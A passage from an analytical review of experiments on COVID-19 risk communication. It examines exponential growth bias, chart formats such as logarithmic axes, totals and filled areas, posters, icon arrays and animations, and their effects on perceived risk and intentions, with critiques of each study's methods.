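In late March 2020, Adkins showed people the total number of American cases at five weekly intervals and asked them to predict the total three, six and nine days ahead. She randomly assigned them to see the numbers in a table, as a line graph or in the text of a news article. In April she repeated the experiment with newer figures, which were growing at a slower percentage rate.

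| | Data to 27 March, forecast for 5 April | Data to 7 April, forecast for 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Last total shown | 97,000 | 394,000 |
| Average forecast from a table | 281,000 | 718,000 |
| Average forecast from text | 278,000 | 796,000 |
| Average forecast from a graph | 263,000 | 807,000 |
| Actual total | 341,000 | 678,000 |

Participants guessed too low in March and too high in April. Those who saw a table came closest both times, and tables also did better than graphs in a further experiment about an unnamed country. In the two main experiments, people who saw a graph made worse forecasts but were slightly more confident in them. In April, however, people who read the numbers in text did about as badly as those who saw a graph. Adkins suggests that people looking down a table's column notice that each figure is roughly a digit longer than the one before, and continue the pattern.

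The low forecasts in March were partly justified, because growth was already slowing. Cases had grown fivefold in the previous week, and extending that rate would have given about 770,000 cases by 5 April, more than twice the actual number. A forecast of 270,000 may reflect poor arithmetic or a reasonable expectation that lockdowns would have some effect. These explanations are harder to tell apart in forecasts for a real epidemic than in forecasts for Schonger and Sele's imaginary country.

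Adkins also had to exclude many answers. She reports that about 27% of participants predicted a fall in the total, which is impossible, and this led her to design the video lesson. But most of these forecasts were below 1,000, when the last total shown was in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Even someone who expected the epidemic to recede would be unlikely to predict such a large drop within days. Many of these people may have misread the question or answered carelessly, so the 44% in the later test is better evidence of stock–flow errors. Excluding people after random assignment also weakens the comparison between tables and graphs if one format produced more impossible answers than the other.

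### Does correcting the bias raise support for distancing?

Several studies found that people who underestimate exponential growth are less cautious. In an international online study by Banerjee and colleagues, *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), people with a stronger bias reported following fewer of the World Health Organization's recommendations. They were also less alarmed when others broke the rules and had more faith in their government's actions. That faith could be another explanation for the pattern. People who trust their government to contain the virus have a reason to predict fewer cases and may also see less need to protect themselves, however well they understand exponential growth.

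Adkins found weaker correlations. In March, people with higher forecasts reported slightly more distancing (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match), but in April the relationship disappeared. In both months, people with higher forecasts tended to expect restrictions to last longer, although this doesn't show that they supported the restrictions.

Experiments that correct the bias provide better evidence. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people recalled how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the early days and too low for the last ones, underestimating the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals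 did.

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told a randomly chosen group that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace, when in fact the number of patients was doubling every three days. This three-sentence explanation made people's estimates more accurate and raised their support for distancing (P = 0.019). But the control group was not told the doubling time, so some of the extra support may have come from alarm at that fact.

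The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while the other first worked through four intermediate dates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its support for distancing and a lockdown was also higher (P = 0.024). This is the best evidence that working through the doublings can itself change attitudes. The P-values indicate that chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but they do not measure the size of the differences.

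A small replication supports the effect on estimates more than the effect on attitudes. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, tested 124 German politics students in November 2020. The students who received help with the doublings gave estimates 142% higher than the rest. They also approved more of limits on social contacts (P = 0.037), but not clearly more of closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online. Testing four unrelated outcomes gives almost a one-in-five chance of at least one result with P < 0.05, even if the help has no effect. The groups were too small to detect effects below about d = 0.5, so the three unclear results are not strong evidence against an effect.

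Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the original data, and suspect that 10% to 15% of respondents in Lammers's third study did not read the questions properly or answered at random. Careless answers push the average up because a guess can be far too high but cannot fall below zero.

The "correct" answers in these exercises are correct only if cases keep growing at the same rate. The German students learned that American cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and estimated what the total would be after another 15 days. Five more doublings would give 1.6 million, but according to Adkins's figures the actual total one day after that date was 506,000, because the doublings had slowed. A communicator who teaches people to extend the curve should therefore say that it shows what would happen if nothing changed. The tall curve on the flatten-the-curve chart also shows what would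 happen if nothing changed.

### What a logarithmic axis does to the curve

Many news organisations drew COVID-19 charts on a logarithmic axis, where the steps from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are equally tall. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line. This helps experts see whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, but it also makes a dangerous rise look mild.

On a logarithmic axis, "flatten" has yet another meaning, which is that the total number of cases is growing by a smaller percentage each week. Suppose the total goes from 1,000 to 2,000, then 3,500, then 5,600 in successive weeks. It doubles, then grows by 75%, then by 60%, so the line bends towards flat. But the number of new cases rises from 1,000 a week to 1,500 and then 2,100, so a reader who takes the flattening curve to mean that fewer people are falling ill is wrong.

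Experiments have had mixed results on whether the choice of a linear or logarithmic axis affects attitudes. Adkins reviews two from 2020 in which it did. Romano and colleagues randomly assigned people to see deaths on one axis or the other, and those who saw the logarithmic version often misunderstood it and worried less. In Ryan and Evers's experiment, people who saw a logarithmic axis also worried less, and they were less willing to distance or wear a mask. Explaining the axis reduced these differences, though it did not remove them. But in the Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues, with about 2,500 people, the axis made no difference to support for stay-at-home orders or to when people expected to return to work.

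The studies did not all measure the same outcomes. A person can worry less and still support an order to stay at home, so the Canadian result does not contradict the findings on worry. The Canadian result fits less well with Ryan and Evers's results on intentions. Adkins suggests that people respond to the slope of a line, which may also be why charts of total cases sometimes cause more concern than charts of daily cases. In the Canadian experiment both lines rose. But Ryan and Evers found less concern with a logarithmic axis whatever the slope, so Adkins's suggestion explains only some of the results.

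### From a lesson to a glance

Correcting people's misunderstanding of growth can raise their stated support for distancing. In Adkins's experiment, the only one of these that reports the size of the change over several weeks, support rose by 2 to 4 points out of 100. No study has shown that correcting the misunderstanding changes behaviour. The successful lessons also took much more effort than looking at a chart. Adkins's participants watched several minutes of animation and answered questions about it, and those in Lammers's third study worked out the growth themselves. The three-sentence correction was closest to a chart in length, and an editor could print it as a caption, but it was all text.

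A static chart may even backfire. A few days before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025, *Narrative visualizations*) tested ways to show the risk of catching COVID-19 at the holiday dinner. A static chart lowered people's concern, and a version that explained step by step how the risk built up offset some of that drop. The researchers argue that static charts usually show a result without showing how it came about, so people distrust the result if it surprises them. The flatten-the-curve chart has the same weakness, because it shows that protective measures lower the peak but not how fewer contacts lower it.

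However, the sketch is easier to read than the charts in these experiments. Its main message is that one hump is lower than the other and stays below the line for hospital capacity. People can see that without adding up cases or extending a curve, so someone who failed all seven of Adkins's questions could still have understood the message.

The fall in total infections is harder to see. On a chart of daily cases, the total is the area under the curve, so viewers have to compare the area of a tall, narrow hump with that of a low, wide one. Many of Adkins's participants failed at this same step from daily cases to a total. The popular versions of the chart dropped CDC's label about reducing total cases, and without it most viewers probably couldn't tell from the picture that the total would fall.

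## Do epidemic charts and infographics change perceived risk and intentions?

Epidemic charts and infographics can change how risky a situation seems, usually by a small amount, but they change people's stated plans less reliably. In randomised experiments, the same COVID-19 figures alarmed people more on some charts than on others, and posters that told stories of infection made people slightly more cautious than a standard poster did. Most of these experiments compared graphics with each other, so they show that design matters, but not how much a chart adds to a sentence with the same content or whether publishing a chart is better than publishing nothing.

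### What the comparison group sees

Experiments that show one group a graphic and another group nothing measure the combined effect of the picture and its content. Measuring the effect of the picture alone requires a comparison group that reads the same content in words. Many experiments instead compare two graphics, which helps a health agency choose between them but doesn't show whether either is useful. If one chart leaves readers five points more concerned than the other, both may have raised concern or both may have lowered it.

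These three comparisons are easy to confuse because reports of each tend to say that a graphic "increased" something. The comparison group may look at an unrelated picture so that both groups spend the same time on the task. This still tests the graphic against no message, because the picture has nothing to do with the outcome.

### Totals against daily figures

More than a third of British adults used the government's COVID-19 dashboard, according to a survey cited by Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. Designers of such pages must choose between showing total cases and daily cases, and the choice affects what viewers conclude, even though neither option is deceptive. By contrast, a chart from Georgia's health department was deceptive because it put the dates out of order and so seemed to show a decline.

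Nicholas Reinholtz, Sam Maglio and Stephen Spiller showed 596 people 20 days of case data from one American state, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Graphic Presentation of COVID-19 Data Can Skew Perceptions of Risk* reports. Some people saw the total and others saw the daily figures, for a period when daily cases were either falling or rising. When daily cases were falling, people who saw the total judged the risk to be higher. When daily cases were rising, both charts sloped upwards and people judged the risk about the same. (The article dates the falling figures to late March 2020 and the rising ones to May. These may be the wrong way round, because total American cases more than tripled in the nine days after 27 March.)

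People who saw daily cases were more willing to eat out, have visitors or use public transport than those who saw total cases, whether cases were falling or rising. When cases were rising, the two groups rated the risk similarly but had different plans. This may be because totals are larger. A state with 500 new cases a day may have had 20,000 in total, and the larger number may put people off going out even if they do not rate the risk any higher. The researchers had not expected this result, so it needs replication more than the risk result does. Reinholtz, Spiller and Maglio (2020), in *Stock Flow Coronavirus JEP:A 2020-11-05*, had publicly registered a study of the two formats before collecting its data, which makes it harder to select a favourable outcome afterwards.

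Other experiments found a closer link between perceived risk and intentions. Jung (2023), in *How People Use Information About Changes in Infections and Disease Prevalence*, reports that news of rising or falling infections consistently changed people's perceived risk, and that their intentions changed with it. The number of people currently infected mattered only when infections were moving steadily in one direction. Jung concludes that the information changed intentions by changing perceived risk. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the information had an effect, because researchers cannot randomly assign perceived risk.

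Two larger experiments used real charts of COVID-19 deaths. In one, researchers asked 1,200 Californians in October 2020 to rate the risk to themselves and to a typical younger and older person, before and after studying one of 16 randomly assigned charts for at least 90 seconds. The charts came from the group whose forecasts the CDC published. Charts of total deaths raised the ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but charts of weekly deaths made no reliable difference.

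Weekly deaths in California were falling at the time, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the format from that of the slope. The researchers ran another experiment in December with 1,350 people in California and New York. Californian deaths were now rising on both kinds of chart, and both raised the ratings. In New York, where the lines were flatter, the chart of totals had a smaller effect and the weekly chart had none. This supports the idea that people respond to the slope of a line, and a line of totals can never slope downwards.

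UCLA's article suggests that authorities could use totals to nudge people towards caution. The nudge would work by making the chart less informative about the present. If daily cases in a town fall from 1,000 to 100, the chance of meeting someone infectious drops sharply, but the total keeps rising. A reader who sees only the total may stay just as worried. Schneider and colleagues distinguish communication that aims to inform, which they would judge by whether people understand their situation, from communication that aims to persuade, which they would judge by whether people do as the communicator wants. The chart of totals was more persuasive, but the daily chart was a better guide to current risk.

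### Forecast lines and filled areas

Many epidemic charts include a forecast. The charts in the California study showed the forecast's uncertainty in several ways, including a shaded band and separate lines from different models. In the December experiment, six separate lines raised risk ratings by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.23 for the other displays. In the October experiment, a narrow band meant to contain the true figure half the time had the smallest effect. It lowered ratings by about 0.2 points on the chart of weekly deaths, which were falling. The researchers noticed this drop only when they looked at the data, so it is less certain than the result for separate lines, which appeared in both experiments. The ratings measured only perceived danger, not whether people thought anything could be done about it.

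Luo, Zhang and Song (2022), in *Design for Pandemic Information*, report much larger effects from a simpler change, though their study was much smaller. They recruited 90 people in China and 90 in the United States and showed each person, for five seconds, a graph of daily cases worldwide drawn as a plain line, a set of bars or an area filled with grey. Participants then rated their anxiety and how strongly they agreed that they would avoid crowded places over the next few days.

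| Graph | Anxiety (1–9) | Intention to avoid crowds (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Bars | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Filled area | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The difference in intentions between the line graph and the filled-area graph is about d = 0.9. The full page of argument that Muis and colleagues tested raised the intention to distance by d = 0.17. It seems unlikely that grey shading under a line, seen for five seconds, is five times as persuasive. With 60 people per graph, the study could reliably detect only differences above about d = 0.5, so the result is probably exaggerated.

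The proposed explanation also lacks support. Luo and colleagues argue that people overestimate quantities that fill a large area. When they asked participants to estimate the number of cases on the last day, the estimates differed between the graphs in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.17). Until other researchers check the result with a larger sample, designers have little reason to expect that filling in a curve will persuade people to stay at home.

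### Infographics and posters

An infographic combines pictures with a few words to make a point, and may contain no data. In *Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested an infographic about why scientists change their advice, which told a story about choosing between butter and margarine at the grocery store. In January 2021, 1,017 American adults spent at least a minute looking at either this infographic or one about how hunting dogs point at their targets. The dog infographic was an irrelevant control, so the experiment tested the science infographic against no message.

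Trust in science, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.07 points in the first group and 0.04 in the control group. The difference was statistically reliable (P = 0.031) but tiny. The researchers detected no effect on intentions to take precautions such as wearing a mask and keeping a distance, either directly or through people's beliefs about COVID-19 misinformation.

This failure is weak evidence about infographics on distancing, because the butter story did not mention the virus or recommend any precaution. The story was also unlikely to change intentions by raising trust in science. In the same data, people with more trust had stronger intentions to take precautions, but even if that entire association were causal, a rise of 0.03 in trust would have increased intentions by no more than about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Agley and colleagues argue that such a small effect on trust is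 still worthwhile because an infographic is cheap to show to millions of people. That is reasonable if the goal is trust itself, but the effect is too small to help a health agency that needs people to take precautions this month.

In the last week of March 2020, Lunn, Timmons and colleagues randomly assigned 500 adults in Ireland to see one of three posters about social distancing (*Motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). The control poster was the health authorities' own design, with cartoon figures standing two metres apart in four settings. The other two used photographs of people standing too close together, with captions describing what would happen next. In one, each person unknowingly infected somebody vulnerable, with lines such as "he's asthmatic". In the other, each person started a chain that infected many others, which the researchers hoped would counteract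 exponential growth bias.

Lunn's team expected nearly everyone to claim to follow the rules, so they used focus groups to find activities that people were unsure about, such as visiting a friend at home or meeting relatives outdoors. Of those who saw either story poster, 65% gave the most cautious answers possible about their own plans, compared with 56% of those who saw the control poster. When asked what they considered acceptable in others, 41% and 34% gave the most cautious answers. The story poster about chains of infection did about as well as the one about vulnerable individuals.

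The evidence for an effect is weaker than the paper's summary implies. With about 167 people in the control group, the difference of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The published coefficients also imply that the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. For comparisons of the full range of answers, conventional two-sided tests would have given P-values of about 0.11 for people's own plans and 0.06 for acceptability. The posters also differed in several ways at once, because the story posters had photographs, more text and a narrative. Lunn and colleagues accepted this because the health department needed to know whether to replace its poster, and adding another group would have left fewer people per poster.

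Participants rated the story posters as less effective and less memorable than the control poster, even though the story posters made them more cautious. Testing a campaign by asking people which version they prefer could therefore favour the less effective one. Some viewers may dislike a poster because it makes them uncomfortable about their own plans, and that discomfort may also be why it works. The lower ratings are also some evidence that participants were not simply trying to please the researchers. However, extra caution may not always be useful. With the story posters, 18% of people said they would definitely not take a walk in their neighbourhood, compared with 11% with the control poster, a difference of borderline reliability.

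Messages that ask for too much may provoke resistance. *Applying harm reduction to COVID-19 prevention* (2021) reports a randomised experiment in which 476 people saw an infographic of either low-risk activities, such as camping, or high-risk ones, such as concerts, and then read advice either to socialise in moderation or to avoid socialising altogether. The moderate advice felt less threatening to people's freedom than the stricter advice, but only after the low-risk infographic. People who were more willing to risk infection found every version more threatening. Among these people, moderate advice strengthened intentions to follow the guidelines when it came after the high-risk infographic.

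That last result concerns the people a health agency would most like to reach, but it depends on a particular combination of picture, advice and viewer. At most about 120 people saw each combination, and fewer were both willing to risk infection and in the relevant group. The control groups also saw infographics, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the pictures was better than no picture.

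Interactive graphics let people enter their own circumstances. According to *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, people were less willing to attend risky events after using a website to learn their chance of exposure. The change was largest among those who had underestimated the risk. Some of that pattern would appear even if the website had no effect, because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time. People from liberal-leaning counties were also more likely to use the website, so its users did not represent the public as a whole.

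### Icon arrays and anecdotes

An icon array is a grid of identical symbols, with some coloured to show how many people out of the total are affected. It addresses the problem that equivalent numbers can feel different when worded differently. Schneider and colleagues report that people generally see "5%" as less likely than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". People are also more willing to choose a treatment when told its survival rate is 95% than when told its death rate is 5%. An icon array avoids this one-sided framing by showing the people who die and the people who survive in the same picture.

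Icon arrays may be especially useful for very small risks. In 2021 many Americans worried about rare blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Fansher and colleagues (2022), in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, report two randomised studies in which an icon array with one marked dot among a million made people less concerned about this risk.

Even researchers can make mistakes with numbers this small. A later paper by Fansher's group describes the array of a million dots as showing a risk of about 0.000001%, but one in a million is 0.0001%, a hundred times as large. This mistake is much easier to make with decimals than with dots.

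The side effect in the vaccine studies was much rarer than many people feared, so accurate icon arrays gave them a reason to worry less. This does not show that icon arrays are calming in general, because an accurate array should worry people more if they underestimate a danger. Fansher and colleagues hoped for that effect in their Thanksgiving experiment, which used icon arrays in a step-by-step graphic to explain the risk of a family dinner.

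The study ran on 25 November 2020, the day before Thanksgiving, and analysed answers from 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their home. Everyone first rated their concern from 0 to 100. One group then saw only a bar graph, which gave a 40% chance that at least one of ten guests would be infected. Another saw the step-by-step version. A third read a one-page personal account of catching COVID-19 at a holiday dinner, and a fourth saw the bar graph with a paragraph from that account.

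| What people saw | Average change in concern (0–100) | Average change in estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar graph | −5 | +8 |
| Bar graph and a paragraph of the anecdote | +1 | +6 |
| Step-by-step graphic | +1 | +14 |
| Full anecdote | +4 | +13 |

People who saw the bar graph raised their estimate of the risk but became less concerned about it, so the graph's apparent effect depends on which of the two is measured. Because the researchers ran 20 tests, they set a strict threshold of P < 0.0025. Only the full anecdote met this threshold when compared with the bar graph. The step-by-step graphic did not (P = 0.009), so its advantage is less certain. The study had no group without a message, so it can't show whether concern fell simply because people answered the same questions twice.

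The 40% figure may also have given careful readers a reason for doubt. The graphic was based on an assumed infection rate of 4%, and ten times 4% is 40%. But multiplying is correct only if no two infected people sit at the same table. If guests are seated at random, the probability that at least one of ten is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

The anecdote contained no statistics, so its advantage shows that a vivid story can worry people more than a number on a chart, not that words work better than pictures. Fansher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zebregs and others, which pooled the results of many studies and found that statistics generally had more influence than anecdotes on beliefs and attitudes, but less on intentions. This would help explain why the Irish story posters changed people's plans, although those posters also contained pictures.

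Showing statistics as a picture may not be enough to counter an anecdote. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* includes an experiment in which 1,539 people read the same statistic about how often a medical treatment, vitamin B-12 injections, worked. The researchers randomly assigned them to see or not see an icon array of the success rate, and to read or not read a negative anecdote. As the title indicates, anecdotes still influenced people's decisions when they had the numbers or a visual aid. The design separates the effect of a picture from the effect of its content, which is rare in this research. Everyone had already read the success rate, so any difference due to the icon array must come from seeing the rate as a picture.

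### How large the effects are

Most of the papers do not report Cohen's d for these comparisons, so the values below are rough conversions from the published averages, percentages and test statistics. They make it easier to compare results measured on different scales.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science infographic against an unrelated one (Agley and colleagues) | Trust in science (1–5) | 0.03 | below 0.1 |
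| Full anecdote against bar graph (Fansher and colleagues) | Concern (0–100) | 8 | 0.3 |
| Step-by-step graphic against bar graph (Fansher and colleagues) | Concern (0–100) | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Total deaths against weekly deaths (Californians, October 2020) | Perceived risk (1–7) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Story posters against standard poster (Lunn and colleagues) | Most cautious plans | 9 percentage points | 0.2 |
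| Filled area against line (Luo and colleagues) | Intention to avoid crowds (1–9) | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Apart from the smallest study, the results suggest that a better design changes concern, perceived risk or plans by about d = 0.2. This is a useful gain when both designs cost the same to print, but adding a graphic to a campaign would not necessarily produce the same gain. The only row that compares a graphic with no message shows an even smaller effect, on an outcome far from behaviour. No row compares an epidemic chart with the same information in words, so these experiments can't show whether drawing the flatten-the-curve chart was better than describing it.

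The online setting probably makes the effects look larger than they would in ordinary life. Some participants had to wait a minute or more before moving on, whereas someone scrolling through the news may look at a chart for two seconds. Participants also differ from the people at greatest risk. The Californians in the October experiment were 33 years old on average, and COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old. On the other hand, participants usually saw a graphic once, while the public saw charts every day for months. Repetition might strengthen a small effect or lead people to ignore the charts, and a single session cannot show which.

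A further limit is that people don't always do what they intend. The Thanksgiving experiment is unusual because participants answered questions about a specific event and later reported what they had done. About four weeks later, 407 of the 532 answered a second survey. The differences in concern had disappeared, and the groups were about equally likely to report changing their plans at the last minute. Only 80 people had done so, which is unsurprising given a day's notice. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of up to 16 percentage points.

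## Can a graphic make people feel that a threat can be controlled?

There is little good evidence that a graphic can make people feel that a threat can be controlled. In a randomised experiment with forecast charts, people who saw a chart had less confidence in masks than people who read the same health alert without one. In Guatemala, people became more confident after watching wordless animations that they could take precautions and, to a lesser extent, that some of the precautions worked. But that study had no control group, and it did not measure whether viewers thought the country could control the epidemic.

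A feeling of control can mean "I can do this" (self-efficacy), "this works" (response efficacy) or "we can control it" (perceived controllability). Each belief needs different evidence. A picture of someone keeping their distance at a market may help viewers feel able to do the same, but it doesn't show whether distancing prevents infections. A comparison of outcomes with and without distancing would show that, but not whether enough other people will keep their distance.

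### A forecast chart that lowered confidence

In *Vivifying Outbreaks*, Smith, Su and colleagues (2024) asked 236 Americans to read an alert about Guttula, an invented airborne virus. The alert described the virus's symptoms, consequences and treatment, and recommended masks and social distancing. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the alert by itself or with one of eight forecast charts modelled on a CDC chart from late 2020. Each chart showed weekly cases or deaths rising over the past three or four weeks and continuing to rise in a forecast for the next one or two weeks, with shaded bands for uncertainty.

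Participants then rated how serious the virus was, how likely they were to catch it and how urgent the situation felt. The researchers averaged these answers into one score for urgent threat. They also asked whether each precaution was effective and whether it was easy to carry out, and combined the two answers into one score for confidence in that precaution.

| Average score (1–5) | No chart | Chart of cases | Chart of deaths | Any chart compared with none |
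|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent threat | 4.14 | 3.96 | 3.85 | d = −0.38 (P = 0.033) |
| Confidence in masks | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.97 | d = −0.48 (P = 0.008) |
| Confidence in distancing | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.97 | d = −0.14 (P = 0.42) |

The people without a chart read the same alert but did not get the forecast in words. The experiment therefore tests whether a health agency should add a forecast chart to a written warning. It can't show whether a sentence giving the same forecast would also have lowered the scores.

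Smith and colleagues suggest that a steeply rising line may make people think a problem is too big for masks to solve, and that others have already tried and failed. This could explain why people who saw a chart had less confidence in masks, but not why they felt less threatened, since an outbreak that looks overwhelming should feel more threatening. The researchers also suggest that people may distrust the chart, which would explain both results. They cite an experiment by Padilla and colleagues in which people trusted simple charts more than charts with uncertainty bands, and a study of genetic risk in which people found statistics less persuasive when a graphic accompanied them, but they did not measure trust in their own experiment.

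The numbers may also have reassured people. The vertical axis went up to a million cases or 20,000 deaths a week. A million is about 0.3% of the American population, and someone who had just read a list of alarming symptoms may have imagined something worse. This might be why the charts of deaths, with their smaller numbers, produced the lowest scores, although death is the worse outcome.

The results are less certain than the P-values suggest. Only 38 people read the alert without a chart, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.5 or more. The true effect on confidence in masks could plausibly be from −0.1 to −0.8. The result for distancing is just as imprecise, so the experiment does not show that charts affect confidence in masks but not in distancing. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for their number. Correcting for just the three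 comparisons in the last column of the table would have left the result for masks significant, but not the result for threat. The researchers decided to combine the ratings after seeing how strongly the answers were correlated. We can't tell from the combined score whether people came to doubt masks or their own ability to wear one.

The paper reports d = 0.57 for the gap in confidence in masks between people who saw a chart of cases and people who saw no chart, but that number seems to belong to a different comparison. The paper's averages and spreads imply about 0.39 for charts of cases and about 0.57 for charts of deaths, each compared with no chart.

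The analysis of intentions needs even more care. Smith and colleagues estimated how much the charts changed people's willingness to wear a mask by changing threat and confidence. They report a positive indirect effect of 0.15. But the charts lowered both threat and confidence, and people with lower scores on these were less willing to wear a mask, so the effect should be negative unless the researchers coded the groups the other way round. Their other results allow a rough check. One extra point of confidence in masks went with 0.71 points more willingness, and one extra point of threat with 0.15. The charts lowered confidence by 0.35 points and threat by 0.24, so the expected change in willingness is

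−(0.35 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.15) ≈ −0.28

on a five-point scale. This assumes that confidence and threat cause willingness, which the experiment did not test. For distancing, the reported confidence interval excludes zero but the P-value is 0.084, and these normally agree. The article does not directly compare the intentions of people who saw a chart with those of people who didn't, so it is better evidence about beliefs than about plans.

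### One future or two

Each of the eight charts showed one possible future, while the flatten-the-curve chart shows two and the action that makes the difference between them. Showing both matters for response efficacy, because believing that a precaution works means believing that things would be worse without it. A single rising line can't show this, so if cases rise while people are wearing masks, a viewer may conclude that masks have failed, even if cases would have risen twice as fast without them.

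Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish forecasts, which show what will probably happen, from projections, which show what would happen under different measures. They say their results may not apply to projections, which could be useful for showing that a measure works, and they leave the question to future research. Their experiment is therefore a reason to be careful with forecast charts, but only weak evidence against the flatten-the-curve chart.

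A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give everyone the same alert and randomly assign them to see no chart, only the tall curve, both curves, or a description of both curves in words. Comparing people who saw one curve with people who saw both would show the effect of adding the low curve, which represents the better future. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would require about 1,600 people in total. Researchers should ask about the three beliefs separately, because the low curve could strengthen the belief that distancing works without making anyone feel more able to do it. They should also measure perceived risk, because the low curve might make the outbreak seem less threatening.

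A Polish experiment included a chart that partly resembled this contrast. For *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* (2020), Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues randomly assigned 253 students to five groups in late March 2020. One group saw the total number of cases in Poland. Another saw that total next to those of Spain, South Korea, Germany, Norway and Japan, with a note that countries differed in when they took measures, how much they tested and how people behaved. By then South Korea's total had almost levelled off while Spain's was climbing steeply, so students could see that some countries were doing much better than others.

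Neither chart made students more willing to take precautions over the following months. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness was 0.01 points below the control group's with the Polish chart and 0.06 points below it with the international one. With about 50 students in each group, these results do not rule out a gain of around d = 0.3.

The procedure may also have hidden an effect. Before stating their intentions, all the students estimated how many cases Poland would have if most people followed the rules and how many if most people didn't, so the control group had also thought about both outcomes. Students whose two estimates were further apart were slightly more willing to take precautions (a correlation of 0.18), but the relationship disappeared when the researchers adjusted for worry, perceived risk and other responses to the pandemic.

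### Showing people what to do

Graphics meant to increase self-efficacy usually show an action instead of a curve. *A pre- and post-intervention study testing the effect of exposure to languageless animated images* (O'Brien, Vijaykumar and colleagues, 2022) tested four short wordless animations in early 2021 on 308 adults in Guatemala, where people speak 25 official languages. The animations were set in the countryside or the city and featured families or young people. They drew on social cognitive theory, according to which watching others do something makes people more confident that they can do it.

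Everyone answered the same questions at the start and after each of three animations. The table shows how much the answers changed after the first animation. Each value is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so it isn't directly comparable with Cohen's d for two separate groups.

| Precaution | "I can do this" | "I intend to do this" | "This will reduce my risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
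| Keeping a distance | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Wearing a mask | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Washing hands | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For masks, people became more confident that they could wear one but no more convinced that masks worked. This fits the idea that watching someone do something mainly affects self-efficacy. It could also be a ceiling effect, because 81% already thought that failing to wear a mask correctly greatly increased their risk. Confidence had more room to rise because the questions about it covered awkward situations, such as being near people who were not wearing their masks properly.

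The study had no control group, so people may have given higher ratings just to please the researchers. The gains were much smaller for handwashing than for the other two precautions, but this is little evidence against that explanation, because most people already washed their hands as soon as they got home and had little room to report an improvement.

Confidence in keeping a distance rose again after the second animation but not after the third. Confidence in handwashing was back near its starting level by the end. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be one reason the gains did not last, and they warn health agencies against assuming that more animations are always better.

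In the Polish experiment, one group did a writing exercise meant to raise self-efficacy, describing at least three things they could do to protect themselves and their families. Their willingness to take precautions was 0.11 points lower than the control group's, a difference well within the range of chance. Sobkow and colleagues did not check whether the exercise made students feel more capable. It may not have, or feeling more capable may have made no difference to students whose average willingness was already 5.9 out of 7.

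Only one exercise seemed to change intentions. Students who imagined positive consequences of the pandemic, such as fewer cases of flu, were 0.38 points less willing to take precautions than the control group (P = 0.021). This was one of four comparisons with the control group, so it may be a chance result. The result is still a reason to distinguish between kinds of hope when designing a message, because hoping that some good will come of a pandemic gives people no reason to think their own precautions will help.

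Feeling able to take a precaution may also matter less than knowing how to deal with obstacles. Lin, Imani and colleagues (2020) surveyed Iranian adults early in the pandemic for *Using an integrated social cognition model to predict COVID‐19 preventive behaviours*, and found that planning for obstacles best predicted the precautions people reported a week later. The survey was correlational and did not test a graphic, but it suggests that a graphic could show someone turning down a dinner invitation instead of just two figures standing apart.

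### From "this works" to "we can control it"

Someone can believe everything on a flatten-the-curve chart and still expect the tall curve, because they doubt that enough people will reduce their contacts.

Suppose a woman thinks distancing has an 80% chance of keeping hospitals from overflowing if most people do it, and a 50% chance that most people will. Ignoring other ways to control the outbreak, she should put the chance of success at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). A chart that removed all her doubts about whether distancing works would raise this to only 50%, while good evidence that nearly everyone is complying would raise it to almost 80%. A photograph of empty streets might therefore increase her sense of control more than a better drawing of the curves, although none of these studies tested such a photograph.

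This may help explain why people in Li and Molder's Wisconsin survey who had seen the chart were no more confident that society could control the pandemic. The low curve may look more achievable in a country where people can see their neighbours staying at home.

Sobkow and colleagues measured what they called controllability with three statements about whether following the rules makes sense, whether respondents could influence their own family's chance of infection, and whether people have any influence on the course of the epidemic. A person can agree with one of these and reject another, which may be why the score had a low reliability of 0.51, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers. Students with higher scores were more willing to take precautions (a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for perceived risk). But the researchers did not assign controllability at random, and students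 who were already taking precautions may have preferred to believe that the precautions would help. The experiment's main results concern intentions, so they do not show whether either chart changed perceived controllability.

### When a greater danger makes precautions seem pointless

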